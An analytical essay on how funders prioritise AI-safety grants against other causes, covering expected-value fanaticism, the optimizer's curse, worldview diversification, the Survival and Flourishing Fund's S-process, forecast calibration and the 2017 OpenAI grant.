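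Rethink Priorities' 2026 model, Donor Compass, has the same difficulty. *How the Donor Compass model works* scores several charitable funds under two attitudes to risk. The first takes the plain average of all outcomes. The second, called upside-sceptical, gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile and rapidly less to those above it, until the best 0.1% get none.

| | Plain average | Upside-sceptical |
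|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity fund | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The AI fund's positive value comes entirely from the best few percent of its possible outcomes. Without them, the fund appears to do enormous harm, while GiveWell's score hardly changes. The negative score doesn't show that AI grants are harmful on balance, because this method discounts the best outcomes but gives the worst full weight. In a plain average of all outcomes, the biosecurity fund scores ten times higher than the AI fund, but Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* expresses less confidence in how it divides money among catastrophic risks than in the rest of its recommendations.

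The estimated value of other causes also depends on guesses about AI. If AI transforms the world, today's health and animal charities may achieve less than expected, so the 2026 model cuts the value of every cause except AI by 40%. A Rethink Priorities staff member said he chose this figure after informally asking several people. So far the model has directed little money. According to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*, the first payout was just over $700,000 across all causes, a tiny fraction of what Coefficient Giving spends on AI safety alone.

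### Pascal's mugging

With numbers like 10³¹, a funder can let a tiny chance of a vast benefit decide everything, like the victim in Pascal's Mugging. Suppose the future contains 10³² years of human life, roughly the figure Rethink Priorities uses, and a $10 million project has one chance in 10²⁰ of saving it. The project's expected value is a trillion years of life. At 19 healthy years per $1,000, the same money spent on malaria nets would buy about 190,000 years. The project therefore looks about five million times better, although it is practically certain to fail. A project with one chance in 10¹⁹ would look ten times better still, even though nobody can tell those two probabilities apart.

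A calculation can determine where the money goes even if the donor mostly doubts it. In one example, Rethink Priorities imagines a donor with $10 million who is 80% confident in the upside-sceptical view and 20% confident in the plain average. If the donor averages the scores by confidence, the biosecurity fund scores 0.2 × 1.12 × 10³¹ − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10²⁹, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰, and receives all the money. Under the upside-sceptical view alone, GiveWell would have received it all. Averaging can also rule out a cause, since the AI fund's score stays below zero unless the donor is at least 96% confident in the plain average. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* calls it *fanaticism* when one extreme view controls the budget, and the organisation combines several methods partly to prevent this.

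Rethink Priorities also explains why the fund doesn't give everything to AI, despite the large potential scale. One reason it gives is that many AI projects are unlikely to succeed. This doesn't resolve the problem, because expected value already includes the chance of failure, and the enormous stakes outweigh it. Two of its other reasons, aversion to risk and doubt about whether anyone can predict effects on the far future, are stronger because they change the rule for making decisions.

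Most funders and researchers who work on AI risk deny that they are falling for a Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities they give for a catastrophe are mostly well above one in a million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* made the same argument. But a grant's value depends on the probability that it makes the difference. If $1 billion lowers the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), a $10 million grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Funding it still isn't a mugging. People fasten their seat belts for short drives, when the chance that the belt will save them is even smaller, and the effects of many such grants add up. Spending $10 billion at the same rate would give funders a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is comparable to the odds that governments accept when they prepare for rare disasters.

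They also argue that the work is worth funding even if future generations don't count. This is right at $1,250 per life, but not if $1 billion buys a net reduction in risk of less than about 0.3 basis points. Below that point, a funder who still prefers AI work to malaria nets must be counting future people, and a great many of them if the reduction is small enough. According to Duffy, even Lifland, whose estimated costs per life are low, suggested that putting existential risk ahead of other causes on cost-effectiveness probably requires giving future generations some weight.

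A funder may be making an ordinary bet or a Pascalian one, depending on a quantity nobody has measured. To avoid Pascalian bets, a funder can ignore benefits beyond the next century or so, as Duffy did, and see which grants still look worthwhile.

### Why the best-looking grant disappoints

Funders usually compare the estimated cost-effectiveness of many grants and fund those that look best. This exposes them to the optimizer's curse, which means that even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest is probably too high.

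Suppose a funder has 100 proposals for reducing AI risk, and each would reduce the risk by one basis point per $1 billion. Staff estimate the cost-effectiveness of each proposal separately, with errors that are typically a factor of three in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be about 15 times too high, so the funder will think it has found a way to save lives for about $80 each when the true cost is $1,250. If the typical error is a factor of ten, the proposal with the highest estimate will look about 300 times better than it is.

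If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the funder may still do best to choose the highest, and will only be disappointed by the result. The optimizer's curse matters more when comparing causes. Health charities' programs have been tested in trials, so estimates of their cost-effectiveness might typically be off by only 20%. The highest-rated of 100 equally good charities would then look about 1.6 times as good as it is. The highest-rated AI grant will often beat that charity simply because people know less about the grant.

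In 2011 Karnofsky proposed shrinking uncertain estimates towards an ordinary value, but this is hard to do for AI grants because nobody knows what that value is. The upside-sceptical scores mark down extreme results more crudely. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says that discounting the top 2.5% of outcomes was a judgement call and that another threshold would have given different results.

A funder can also ask a second team to estimate the winning grant's cost-effectiveness without seeing the first figure. The funder didn't use this second estimate to select the grant, so the curse doesn't inflate it. But for AI grants, the second team would probably take its basis points per dollar from the same few published guesses as the first, and could easily repeat the error.

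## Dividing money without one agreed estimate: worldview diversification and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Some funders have stopped trying to agree on one estimate and instead use a rule for dividing money among people who disagree or among conflicting points of view. Open Philanthropy adopted such a rule in 2016, which it called *worldview diversification*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, uses a quite different rule.

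### Why expected value puts everything on one cause

In the earlier example, $1 billion of AI grants removes one three-hundredth of the risk of extinction. If that risk is 0.9%, AI work saves a life for about $4,170, slightly less than the $4,250 it costs with malaria nets. A funder who counts only people alive today, and thinks each further dollar does as much good as the last, should give everything to AI work. If the risk is 0.8%, AI work costs about $4,690 per life, and the same funder should give everything to nets. The whole budget therefore depends on the difference between 0.9% and 0.8%, which is too small for any forecaster to detect.

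Most comparisons between causes are much less close than this, and they depend on values as well as facts. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky compared malaria nets with campaigns to get hens out of cages. He estimated that the nets cost about $100 per year of human life saved. The campaigns spared over 200 hens per dollar, so if each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should think the campaigns 10,000 times better, and someone who values it a hundredth as much should still think them 100 times better. But someone who thinks chickens don't suffer in a way that matters should give the campaigns nothing.

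Karnofsky used "worldview" for a set of debatable beliefs about morality, facts and how to handle uncertainty that favours one kind of giving. He took seriously the case for backing only the best guess. If a cause looks 10,000 times better than the rest under one worldview, even a 1% chance that the worldview is right makes the cause 100 times better in expectation. Investors spread their money because losing all of it would ruin them, but a foundation that achieves nothing doesn't go bankrupt, so it has less reason to spread its money.

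### Reasons to split the budget

The simplest argument for splitting the money is diminishing returns. Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk, and that beyond this point ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much.

Suppose a funder is choosing among ten causes. A tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best cause and 1 unit in each of the other nine, while the whole budget does 10 units in the best cause. An even split then does 5 + 9 = 14 units, which is more than spending everything on the best cause. If returns diminish in the same way at every scale, the funder could do even better by giving the best cause about 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, which does 15.7 units.

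This expected-value calculation favours a broad split only when the causes are fairly close. If the best cause were 100 times as good as the others, instead of five times, it would get 99% of the money. Karnofsky accepted that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. His case for a broad split therefore depends on his view that the plausible worldviews are "in the same ballpark of expected value". He found this view hard to model formally and compared it to cluster thinking. Someone who trusts the arithmetic about hens, or about trillions of future lives, has no reason to share it.

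Another argument treats worldviews as people with different values who want to be fair to each other. Imagine ten people, each devoted to a different cause, who know that one of them will receive a fortune but not who. If the winner spends all of it on their own cause, that cause gets 2 units of good and the others get nothing, so each person can expect an average of 0.2 units for their cause. If they agree in advance to divide the money equally, every cause gets 1 unit. The eventual winner then achieves half as much for their own cause as they could have, but everyone has good reason to agree beforehand. The agreement is imaginary, and a funder who appeals to it also chooses who takes part. Open Philanthropy included the worldviews that it found highly plausible.

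Splitting money across causes also makes it easier to change priorities later. Hiring specialists and learning a field takes years, but a funder that already has staff in several causes can quickly expand whichever comes to look best. Splitting also helps a funder learn about its own judgement. If it backs ten different long shots, it can hope for at least one success, and should start to worry about its judgement if it gets none.

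Karnofsky recommended worldview diversification only for large funders. Someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year won't run into diminishing returns and can choose the cause they think best.

### The trouble with fixed shares

The simplest way to diversify is to give each worldview a fixed share of the budget every year, but this can achieve less for every worldview than the same money could. Suppose half the budget goes to AI work and half to malaria nets. In the first year, the last $1 million spent on AI removes one unit of risk, and the last $1 million spent on nets saves 200 lives. In the second year, good AI projects are scarce, so the last $1 million spent on AI removes only a quarter of a unit, while nets work as well as before. With fixed shares, the funder gives up the chance to save 200 lives for each unit of risk it removes in the first year, and 800 in the second. The table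 shows what would happen if the funder moved some money instead.

| Change | Risk removed | Lives saved by nets |
|---|---|---|
| First year: move $1 million from nets to AI | 1 unit more | 200 fewer |
| Second year: move $2 million from AI to nets | 0.5 units less | 400 more |
| Both years together | 0.5 units more | 200 more |

Supporters of both causes would prefer the new plan because it reduces risk more and saves more lives. Defenders of fixed shares can't reject it on the grounds that these two benefits have no common measure.

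A better reply is that diversification doesn't require fixed shares. Karnofsky wrote that the term meant only putting significant resources behind several worldviews. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposed dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews, sized partly by how plausible each worldview was, how much was at stake under it and possible "fairness agreements" between them. The supporters of each cause could also trade, with the AI side borrowing in the first year and repaying in the second. There are also practical arguments for steady shares. To make the trade in the table, the funder must know that AI grants have become a quarter as effective, which nobody can measure. Organisations also find it hard to plan if their funding changes with each new guess.

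In practice, Open Philanthropy at first used a looser method than any of these schemes. It funded each cause until returns seemed to fall sharply or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere, and it roughly compared grants with giving cash directly to poor people. Karnofsky called this far from ideal, but it was workable because there was enough money for every grant that met the standard.

Coefficient Giving still supports several causes. It has an explicit standard of benefit per dollar for health grants but not for AI grants. Its commitments to AI safety are on track to nearly triple in 2026, so AI's share of its giving will probably grow unless total giving grows as fast.

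The expected total for AI safety, over $1 billion, far exceeds the tens of millions a year at which Karnofsky expected returns to diminish. If that point hasn't moved since 2016, most of the new money will achieve rather little. Some evidence suggests that it has moved. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalls struggling to find worthy applicants when he first evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were even more, many of them too large for the fund to support fully.

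### Taking turns

The fund divides money among evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, instead of among causes. In 2025, twelve of them recommended grants totalling $34.33 million, all from Tallinn, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). An outside count, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), estimates that 86% went to AI and 7% to biological risks.

The procedure is called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, showing how valuable the next dollar would be after the applicant has received a given amount. An algorithm then goes through the evaluators in turn, giving each one's next portion of money to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most. The evaluators see the results, argue about them and redraw their curves until the final meeting.

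Suppose two evaluators, Ann and Ben, each have $200,000 to give in slices of $100,000. They are considering a laboratory, a think tank and a small journal. The table shows how much each evaluator values the first and second slices that each charity receives, whoever provides them.

| | Ann, first slice | Ann, second slice | Ben, first slice | Ben, second slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
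| Think tank | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Journal | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Ann goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which she values at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to his best option, the journal, which he values at 9. Ann then chooses the think tank's first slice, at 8, over the laboratory's second, at 7. Ben gives his last $100,000 to the laboratory, because he values its second slice at 5, the think tank's second at 4 and the journal's at 2. The laboratory ends up with $200,000 and the other two with $100,000 each. The result would be the same if Ben went first.

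If Ann and Ben had averaged their values instead, the journal would have got nothing, because its first slice averages only 4.5, while the four slices for the laboratory and think tank average between 5 and 8.5. Under the S-process, Ann's zero doesn't count against the journal, because only Ben's curves determine where his money goes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says it designed the system to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that its grants don't represent the group's average opinion.

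This suits hits-based giving, since a committee that needs broad agreement will tend to reject strange projects, including the few that would have been great successes. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who supports a bad project. If each evaluator independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly supporting a harmful project, the chance that at least one of twelve will support it is 46%. In the 2023 round, evaluators could have a grant they objected to publicly marked as controversial, but none did.

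Tallinn, the donor, provides a stronger check. He draws curves for the evaluators just as they do for the applicants, and he can adjust the final grants. In 2025 the fund had three panels, called tracks. It expected the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, with three evaluators each, to direct $2 million to $4 million apiece. The Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, about 41% of the total, while the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million. The outcome therefore depends much more on one donor's trust in particular people than the talk of many perspectives might suggest.

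The 2025 round also included a simulated evaluator, which used the average of all the human evaluators' curves and directed $3.58 million. It gave nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which the Freedom Track recommended $1.56 million, or to SecureBio, a group working on biological risks for which the Main Track recommended $754,000. This fits the idea that the S-process funds projects that averaging would reject, but it doesn't prove it, because the simulated evaluator may have passed over groups that the other evaluators had already funded well.

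### Nine minutes per application

The S-process relies on evaluators understanding the applications they assess. Mowshowitz wrote that in the 2024 and 2025 rounds he spent well over the required hours but had "no way to do a serious investigation" of every promising applicant, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that evaluators in the 2026 round had over 200 applications to assess, even after an initial filter, and were expected to spend about 30 hours. That is about nine minutes per application, without counting meetings. He sometimes spent several times the expected hours and still felt short of time, and he thought the process was "clearly breaking down". If each of the twelve evaluators in 2025 had also worked for 30 hours, they would have allocated about $95,000 for each hour an evaluator worked.

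Zach, another evaluator in the 2026 round, was harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). At one stage the fund asked evaluators to glance at 150 to 200 applications within an hour and score their interest in each, which allows about 20 seconds per application. He doesn't think he read any application in full because they were so long, and says evaluators often worked from AI summaries.

Zach also found that some evaluators' curves didn't match what they believed. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed some of them after Zach disagreed. Mistakes like this matter because the curves are the algorithm's only input. A fellow evaluator who thought Zach might be describing him endorsed the criticisms but said that his figures had made more sense in context.

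The fund's operator replied that evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50 applications and divided the closer investigations among themselves. Thirty hours would then allow 36 minutes per application, which is better but still short for a grant of several hundred thousand dollars. Even Zach guessed that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money.

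### Splitting the bill

Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round. When several donors like the same project, each has a reason to wait for someone else to fund it and save their own money for something only they care about. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process software, launched a platform in 2026 to deal with this problem. Donors can choose projects themselves, follow evaluators or do both, and those who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much they are giving in the round (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*).

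Suppose one donor is giving $6 million and another $2 million, and both want to fund a project that needs $400,000. The first pays three-quarters, or $300,000, and the second pays $100,000. If the second donor thinks the project deserves only $200,000, the two donors split that amount into $150,000 and $50,000, and the first donor pays the remaining $200,000 alone. No donor or evaluator can block another's grant.

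The rule gives donors a reason to make some of their grants elsewhere. Suppose the larger donor wants to spend $4 million of the $6 million on a project that nobody else likes. If the donor paid for it outside the platform, they would have only $2 million in the round, the same as the other donor, and would owe $200,000 for the shared project instead of $300,000. Lightcone Commons admits the algorithm isn't perfect but considers it good enough. Mowshowitz, who agreed to be an evaluator in the first round, thinks people can't exploit the system much without others noticing. That may be true among a few donors who know each other, but it will be harder to rely on if many new ones join.

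Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Evaluators may ignore applications on subjects they don't know, which should ease the shortage of time. They also receive 2% of the money they direct. This fee pays for more careful work, but it gives them a reason to recommend grants that donors already favor.

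### Pricing a researcher

Evaluators' curves don't show how much each of these projects is worth relative to the others. Scott Alexander tried to find out by surveying readers of his blog who had experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports that he received 61 replies and kept 50, excluding the rest mostly because they failed a question that checked whether respondents had understood the task.

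People who manage different amounts of money value a dollar differently, so Alexander measured value in additional technical researchers graduating from a training programme such as MATS, which prepares people to work on AI alignment. Respondents said how many of these researchers other achievements were worth. Their median answer for giving $1 million to a capable grantmaker who shared their values was eight researchers, which works out to $125,000 per researcher.

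Alexander warned that the estimates behind this median varied widely and that many respondents had been very unsure or had found the questions ambiguous. He advised using the results only as a very rough starting point. Commenters calculated that, by these estimates, an AI journalist was worth 1.2 researchers and an academic working on the technical problem was worth five. Improving American AI policy by five percentage points was worth about 65 researchers, or $8.1 million.

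One commenter found the last figure absurdly low for a country that can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. On the same figures, the improvement was worth no more than 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos. Another commenter replied that the best AI think tanks ask for only $2 million to $5 million and seem fairly influential, so a good grantmaker might achieve the improvement for about $8 million. They disagreed partly about what five percentage points meant. Alexander had defined it as moving the middle of the range of possible policies from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Each respondent decided what counted as good, so two people could give the same answer about different policies.

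A commenter who knew MATS's finances said that adding one person to a class costs only $20,000 to $25,000. Comparing that cost with the survey's answers may make the programme look like better value than it is, because the survey asked about a typical graduate, and the extra person whom a larger budget would admit may be less promising. The programme's budget also leaves out what it costs for someone to become a good candidate in the first place. And a single price for all exceptional researchers is of little use if the same commenter is right that the best of them might have over 10,000 times as much impact as the worst.

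### Noise, or a shared mistake?

A median of 50 guesses can be much more accurate than one guess, but only if people err in different directions. If each person's error has a typical size of s, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of the average of n guesses is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With 50 people and no correlation, the error falls to 14% of s. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 71% of s, and asking a million people would hardly reduce it further. Alexander found that separating respondents by their policy or technical experience, or giving more weight to those he trusted, didn't change the answers enough to be interesting. The medians may be robust, or the respondents may all have learned about the field from the same sources.

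In October 2026 Alexander invited people to take a new survey that asks them to value about 80 possible achievements in AI safety. He hopes to model parts of AI grantmaking and perhaps one day automate them. He also asked respondents to take a second version, in which they predict his answers. If their predictions vary widely, much of their disagreement is probably noise from the difficulty of choosing numbers, and averaging will remove most of that noise. If their predictions vary much less than their own valuations, the differences in the first version probably reflect their worldviews. Neither version can reveal a mistake that Alexander and all the respondents share.

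The S-process reduces error less than averaging does, because it deliberately acts on each evaluator's opinion separately, but it keeps the donor from relying entirely on one mistaken person. Worldview diversification likewise keeps a funder from relying on one mistaken worldview, without making any estimate more accurate. How well either method protects the funder depends on how much the people or worldviews differ. The fund's 2025 evaluators included Nate Soares, who put the probability of Carlsmith's scenario above 77%, and people who focus on fairness or freedom. But Tallinn chose whom to trust, and most of the money went to AI.

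The evaluators can also rank AI projects without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. An evaluator who puts the risk at 50% and another who puts it at 1% will both prefer a laboratory to a think tank if they believe the laboratory would remove a larger fraction of the risk for the same money. But these rankings, like those from competing risk models, won't help a donor choose between AI projects and malaria nets.

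## Predicting what a grant will do, and judging it afterwards

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 for decades, if ever, but grantmakers make many small forecasts that they can check sooner, such as that a new laboratory will hire five researchers within a year. They usually don't write these forecasts down. Open Philanthropy's staff did, and by 2022 they had enough results to see how well they predicted their grants' outcomes.

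### Seven hundred predictions

Open Philanthropy's staff began recording numerical probabilities in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Anyone recommending a grant could add predictions to the internal write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Once a prediction's date had passed, the person who made it usually marked it true or false.

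*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviews how staff predictions at Open Philanthropy turned out. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions across all of Open Philanthropy's causes and had marked 743 true or false.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
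| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they felt almost certain. They made only eight such predictions, but if each had a 95% chance of coming true, three or more would fail only about 0.6% of the time. One reader pointed out milder signs of overconfidence in several other rows, where unlikely things happened a little too often and likely things not quite often enough. Another suggested that someone who wants colleagues to approve a grant has a reason to sound sure of it.

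The average Brier score was 0.217, only slightly better than the 0.25 that staff would have got by answering 50% every time. The score has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the shares of predictions that came true, and here it is very small. Uncertainty is the score for always stating the overall rate, which was close to 50%. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't, and its highest possible value here is 0.25. The staff's 0.037 is what someone would get by sorting the predictions into two equal piles, with 69% of one pile coming true and 31% of the other. Staff therefore judged well how unsure to be, but had only a modest ability to tell which predictions would come true. Prieto reports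 that most forecasts took seconds or minutes, and doubts that better ones would be worth the extra work.

The staff were probably somewhat less accurate than the record suggests. They scored their own predictions, and some were as vague as a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good". Of the 1,345 predictions that were due, they had left 487 unscored, mostly because the grant might still come up for renewal, and had given up on assessing another 115. These may have turned out differently from the rest. About half of all predictions looked no more than two years ahead, and only 13% looked four years ahead or more. The longer-range ones were about as accurate as the others, but Prieto suspects that staff made them only when the question looked manageable. In a quarter of the causes he compared, the Brier score was no better than if staff had given every prediction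 a 50% chance. He doesn't name those causes, so the AI team's accuracy could be well above or below the average.

GiveWell found a similar pattern in forecasts about its own grants. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Staff were slightly too pessimistic about things they considered unlikely and slightly too optimistic about things they considered likely. They also expected work, including their own, to finish sooner than it did. In one forecast, they gave a 60% chance that their updated estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but they hadn't updated the estimate by then.

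None of these forecasts is about the risk of catastrophe. A laboratory can hire its five researchers on time and publish everything it promised without reducing that risk. The forecasts also assume that the funder makes the grant, so they can come true even when the grant made no difference, for example because the laboratory would have hired the same people with another donor's money.

### With the donation and without it

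In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, tried to estimate the difference a donation makes. It ran the tool on 18 funding proposals in AI safety and forecast each project's success if a donor gave nothing, part of the sum requested or all of it. The employee who wrote up the results disclosed his interest in the tool.

A donor can't find the difference a grant makes by comparing projects that received money with projects that didn't. Suppose that 100 strong projects each have a 60% chance of success whether or not a particular donor helps, and 100 weak ones have a 20% chance. A donor with good judgement will fund the strong projects, see that they succeed three times as often as the weak ones, and perhaps credit the money with a difference it didn't make. A forecaster can make the same mistake, because a careful donor's decision to back a project is evidence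 that the project is good. FutureSearch wanted only the effect of the money, and its forecast for no donation allows for the possibility that other donors fund the project instead.

Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of catastrophe, so FutureSearch chose signs of uptake instead. For each project, it asked whether, by the end of 2028, an outside body would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. The table shows five of the 18 projects.

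| Project | What would count as success | No donation | Full donation | Full amount | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | 39% | 70% | $1 million | $32,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its outputs | 16% | 26% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
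| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its new research as a basis for action | 12% | 21% | $2.9 million | $322,000 |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism that it supported | 78% | 81% | $171,000 | $57,000 |
| Timaeus | Two unconnected safety groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 49% | $589,000 | $196,000 |

AI Safety Camp does best in the last column, but the outcomes aren't equally valuable. A percentage point costs about 64 times as much at Forethought, so a donor should prefer Forethought only if its outcome is worth more than 64 times as much as the camp's. It could be, since Forethought's outcome involves official policy, while the camp's might be two research projects that somebody found useful. FutureSearch warns that its ranking is not a ranking of merit. To compare the projects properly, a donor would need estimates of what each outcome is worth,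 like those in Alexander's survey of grantmakers, and such estimates are uncertain.

Uptake may also be a poor measure of benefit. A parliamentarian's signature shows that ControlAI has persuaded someone, but not that the policy in the statement would make a catastrophe less likely. The criteria also miss some real influence. FutureSearch notes that many AI developers already privately use tools from the research group Transluce, but this use counts only if an official evaluation names the tools.

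The forecasts for partial donations may be more helpful, because they compare the same project at different levels of funding. In these forecasts, the first $250,000 for ControlAI raises its chance of success from 39% to 54%, and the remaining $750,000 adds only 16 more percentage points. A donor who believes these figures has a reason to give the first $250,000 and consider other projects before giving the rest.

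The most useful finding about Timaeus, more useful than any probability, was that it had merged into Resolution since its 2024 proposal. Coefficient Giving has committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, so another $589,000 would make little difference there. A donor could have learned this with a few minutes' reading, but AI tools can do such reading for every proposal on a long list, which matters when evaluators have nine minutes for each one.

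None of the 18 questions had an answer when FutureSearch published the forecasts. Even in 2029, each project will have received only one amount from a given donor, so at most one of its three forecasts can be tested, and nobody will observe the difference between them. Donors could test the differences as a group only by choosing at random which projects to fund. Across the 18 proposals, the average chance of success is 33% without the donation and 47% with it. Detecting that gap with 80% reliability would take roughly 180 funded projects and 180 unfunded ones.

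### $30 million and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory. According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the relationship with OpenAI mattered more than the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its description of laboratories that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, led the field in research and employed top talent. A close relationship with such a laboratory might strengthen its safety work and make the subject more respectable elsewhere. Open Philanthropy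 also thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Because ten-year plans rarely work out, it preferred being in a position to respond to events over committing to one line of research.

It also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties don't make the reasons wrong, but they made it harder for Open Philanthropy to get an independent opinion of OpenAI, because it relied largely on its advisers to judge the leading laboratories.

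Hoffman suspected that OpenAI gave up the board seat for something other than money. If the sum wasn't important to OpenAI, he reasoned, it must have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. Such an endorsement can have effects that don't appear in any budget, such as influencing where people who worry about AI risk choose to work.

### Safer, or just sooner?

People now disagree sharply about the grant. Defenders say $30 million was a small price for influence over what became one of the most important AI companies. Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant, says Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though Moskovitz isn't sure how much he can share for legal reasons. Critics say the grant helped a company whose products set off a commercial race, leaving everyone less time to prepare. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden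 Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, all else equal, but called it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a force for harm. He said the grant was largely about taking part in the company's early decisions.

This is a case of *sign uncertainty*, which means not knowing whether an action does good or harm on balance. A rough calculation shows how easily the sign can change. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from AI is 3%, and the board seat reduced it by a thousandth, or 0.003 percentage points. Suppose also that each year of lost preparation adds 0.25 points to the risk, one of the figures from Open Philanthropy's early calculation about faster progress. Each lost day then adds about 0.0007 points, so the grant would have done net harm if it brought powerful AI forward by more than about four days.

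Nobody can estimate either effect that precisely. One commenter who defended the grant thought that people motivated by effective altruism had sped up AI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, though he didn't think most of them worked there because of the grant. But by the figures above, if the grant's endorsement of OpenAI accounted for even 3% of a six-month speed-up, the grant did more harm than good.

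Uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm also weakens the case for hits-based giving, in which one great success makes up for many grants that achieve nothing. If one of the failures does as much harm as the success did good, the portfolio does no good overall. The grants with the best chance of a huge success, such as those that give a funder influence over a leading laboratory, may also be the most able to do huge harm. Open Philanthropy didn't discuss in its published reasons whether the grant might speed up dangerous AI.

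### Cluelessness

Everyone's actions have consequences that nobody can foresee, but this is usually no reason to hesitate. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when other people meet and eventually which children they conceive, and one of their descendants might become a murderous dictator. But walking past her could lead to a dictator in the same way. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, and we can decide based on the benefit of getting her across safely. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

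*Complex* cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect large indirect effects in one direction, different reasons to expect them in the other, and no clear way to weigh them. The OpenAI grant is a good example. A seat on the board is a reason to expect safer decisions, while money and endorsement are a reason to expect faster progress. Because these reasons aren't symmetric, nobody can assume that they cancel out and that good and bad effects are equally likely.

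Malaria nets, Greaves's own example, have the same problem. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. So a funder who gives up on AI grants because their effects are too uncertain faces the same problem when funding nets, unless the funder has decided to ignore distant effects.

Greaves considers the possibility that a person in this position shouldn't have a single probability at all, but a range of them. Suppose a funder in 2017 thought the chance that the OpenAI grant would do good was anywhere from 40% to 70%, and that any harm would be as large as the benefit. The expected value then runs from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times that amount. Greaves compares three rules for such cases:

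- Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless another is better at every point in the range, so the funder may make the grant or refuse it.
- Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other is better at any point in the range, so both making the grant and refusing it are wrong.
- Under the third rule, there is no definite answer to whether either choice is permissible.

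She finds the third the most promising explanation of why these decisions feel so uncomfortable. The first two treat both options alike, and people don't usually agonise over such a choice. But she isn't sure that the problem is deep. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most people still manage to decide. A sceptic would say that a funder should simply settle on a probability and act on it.

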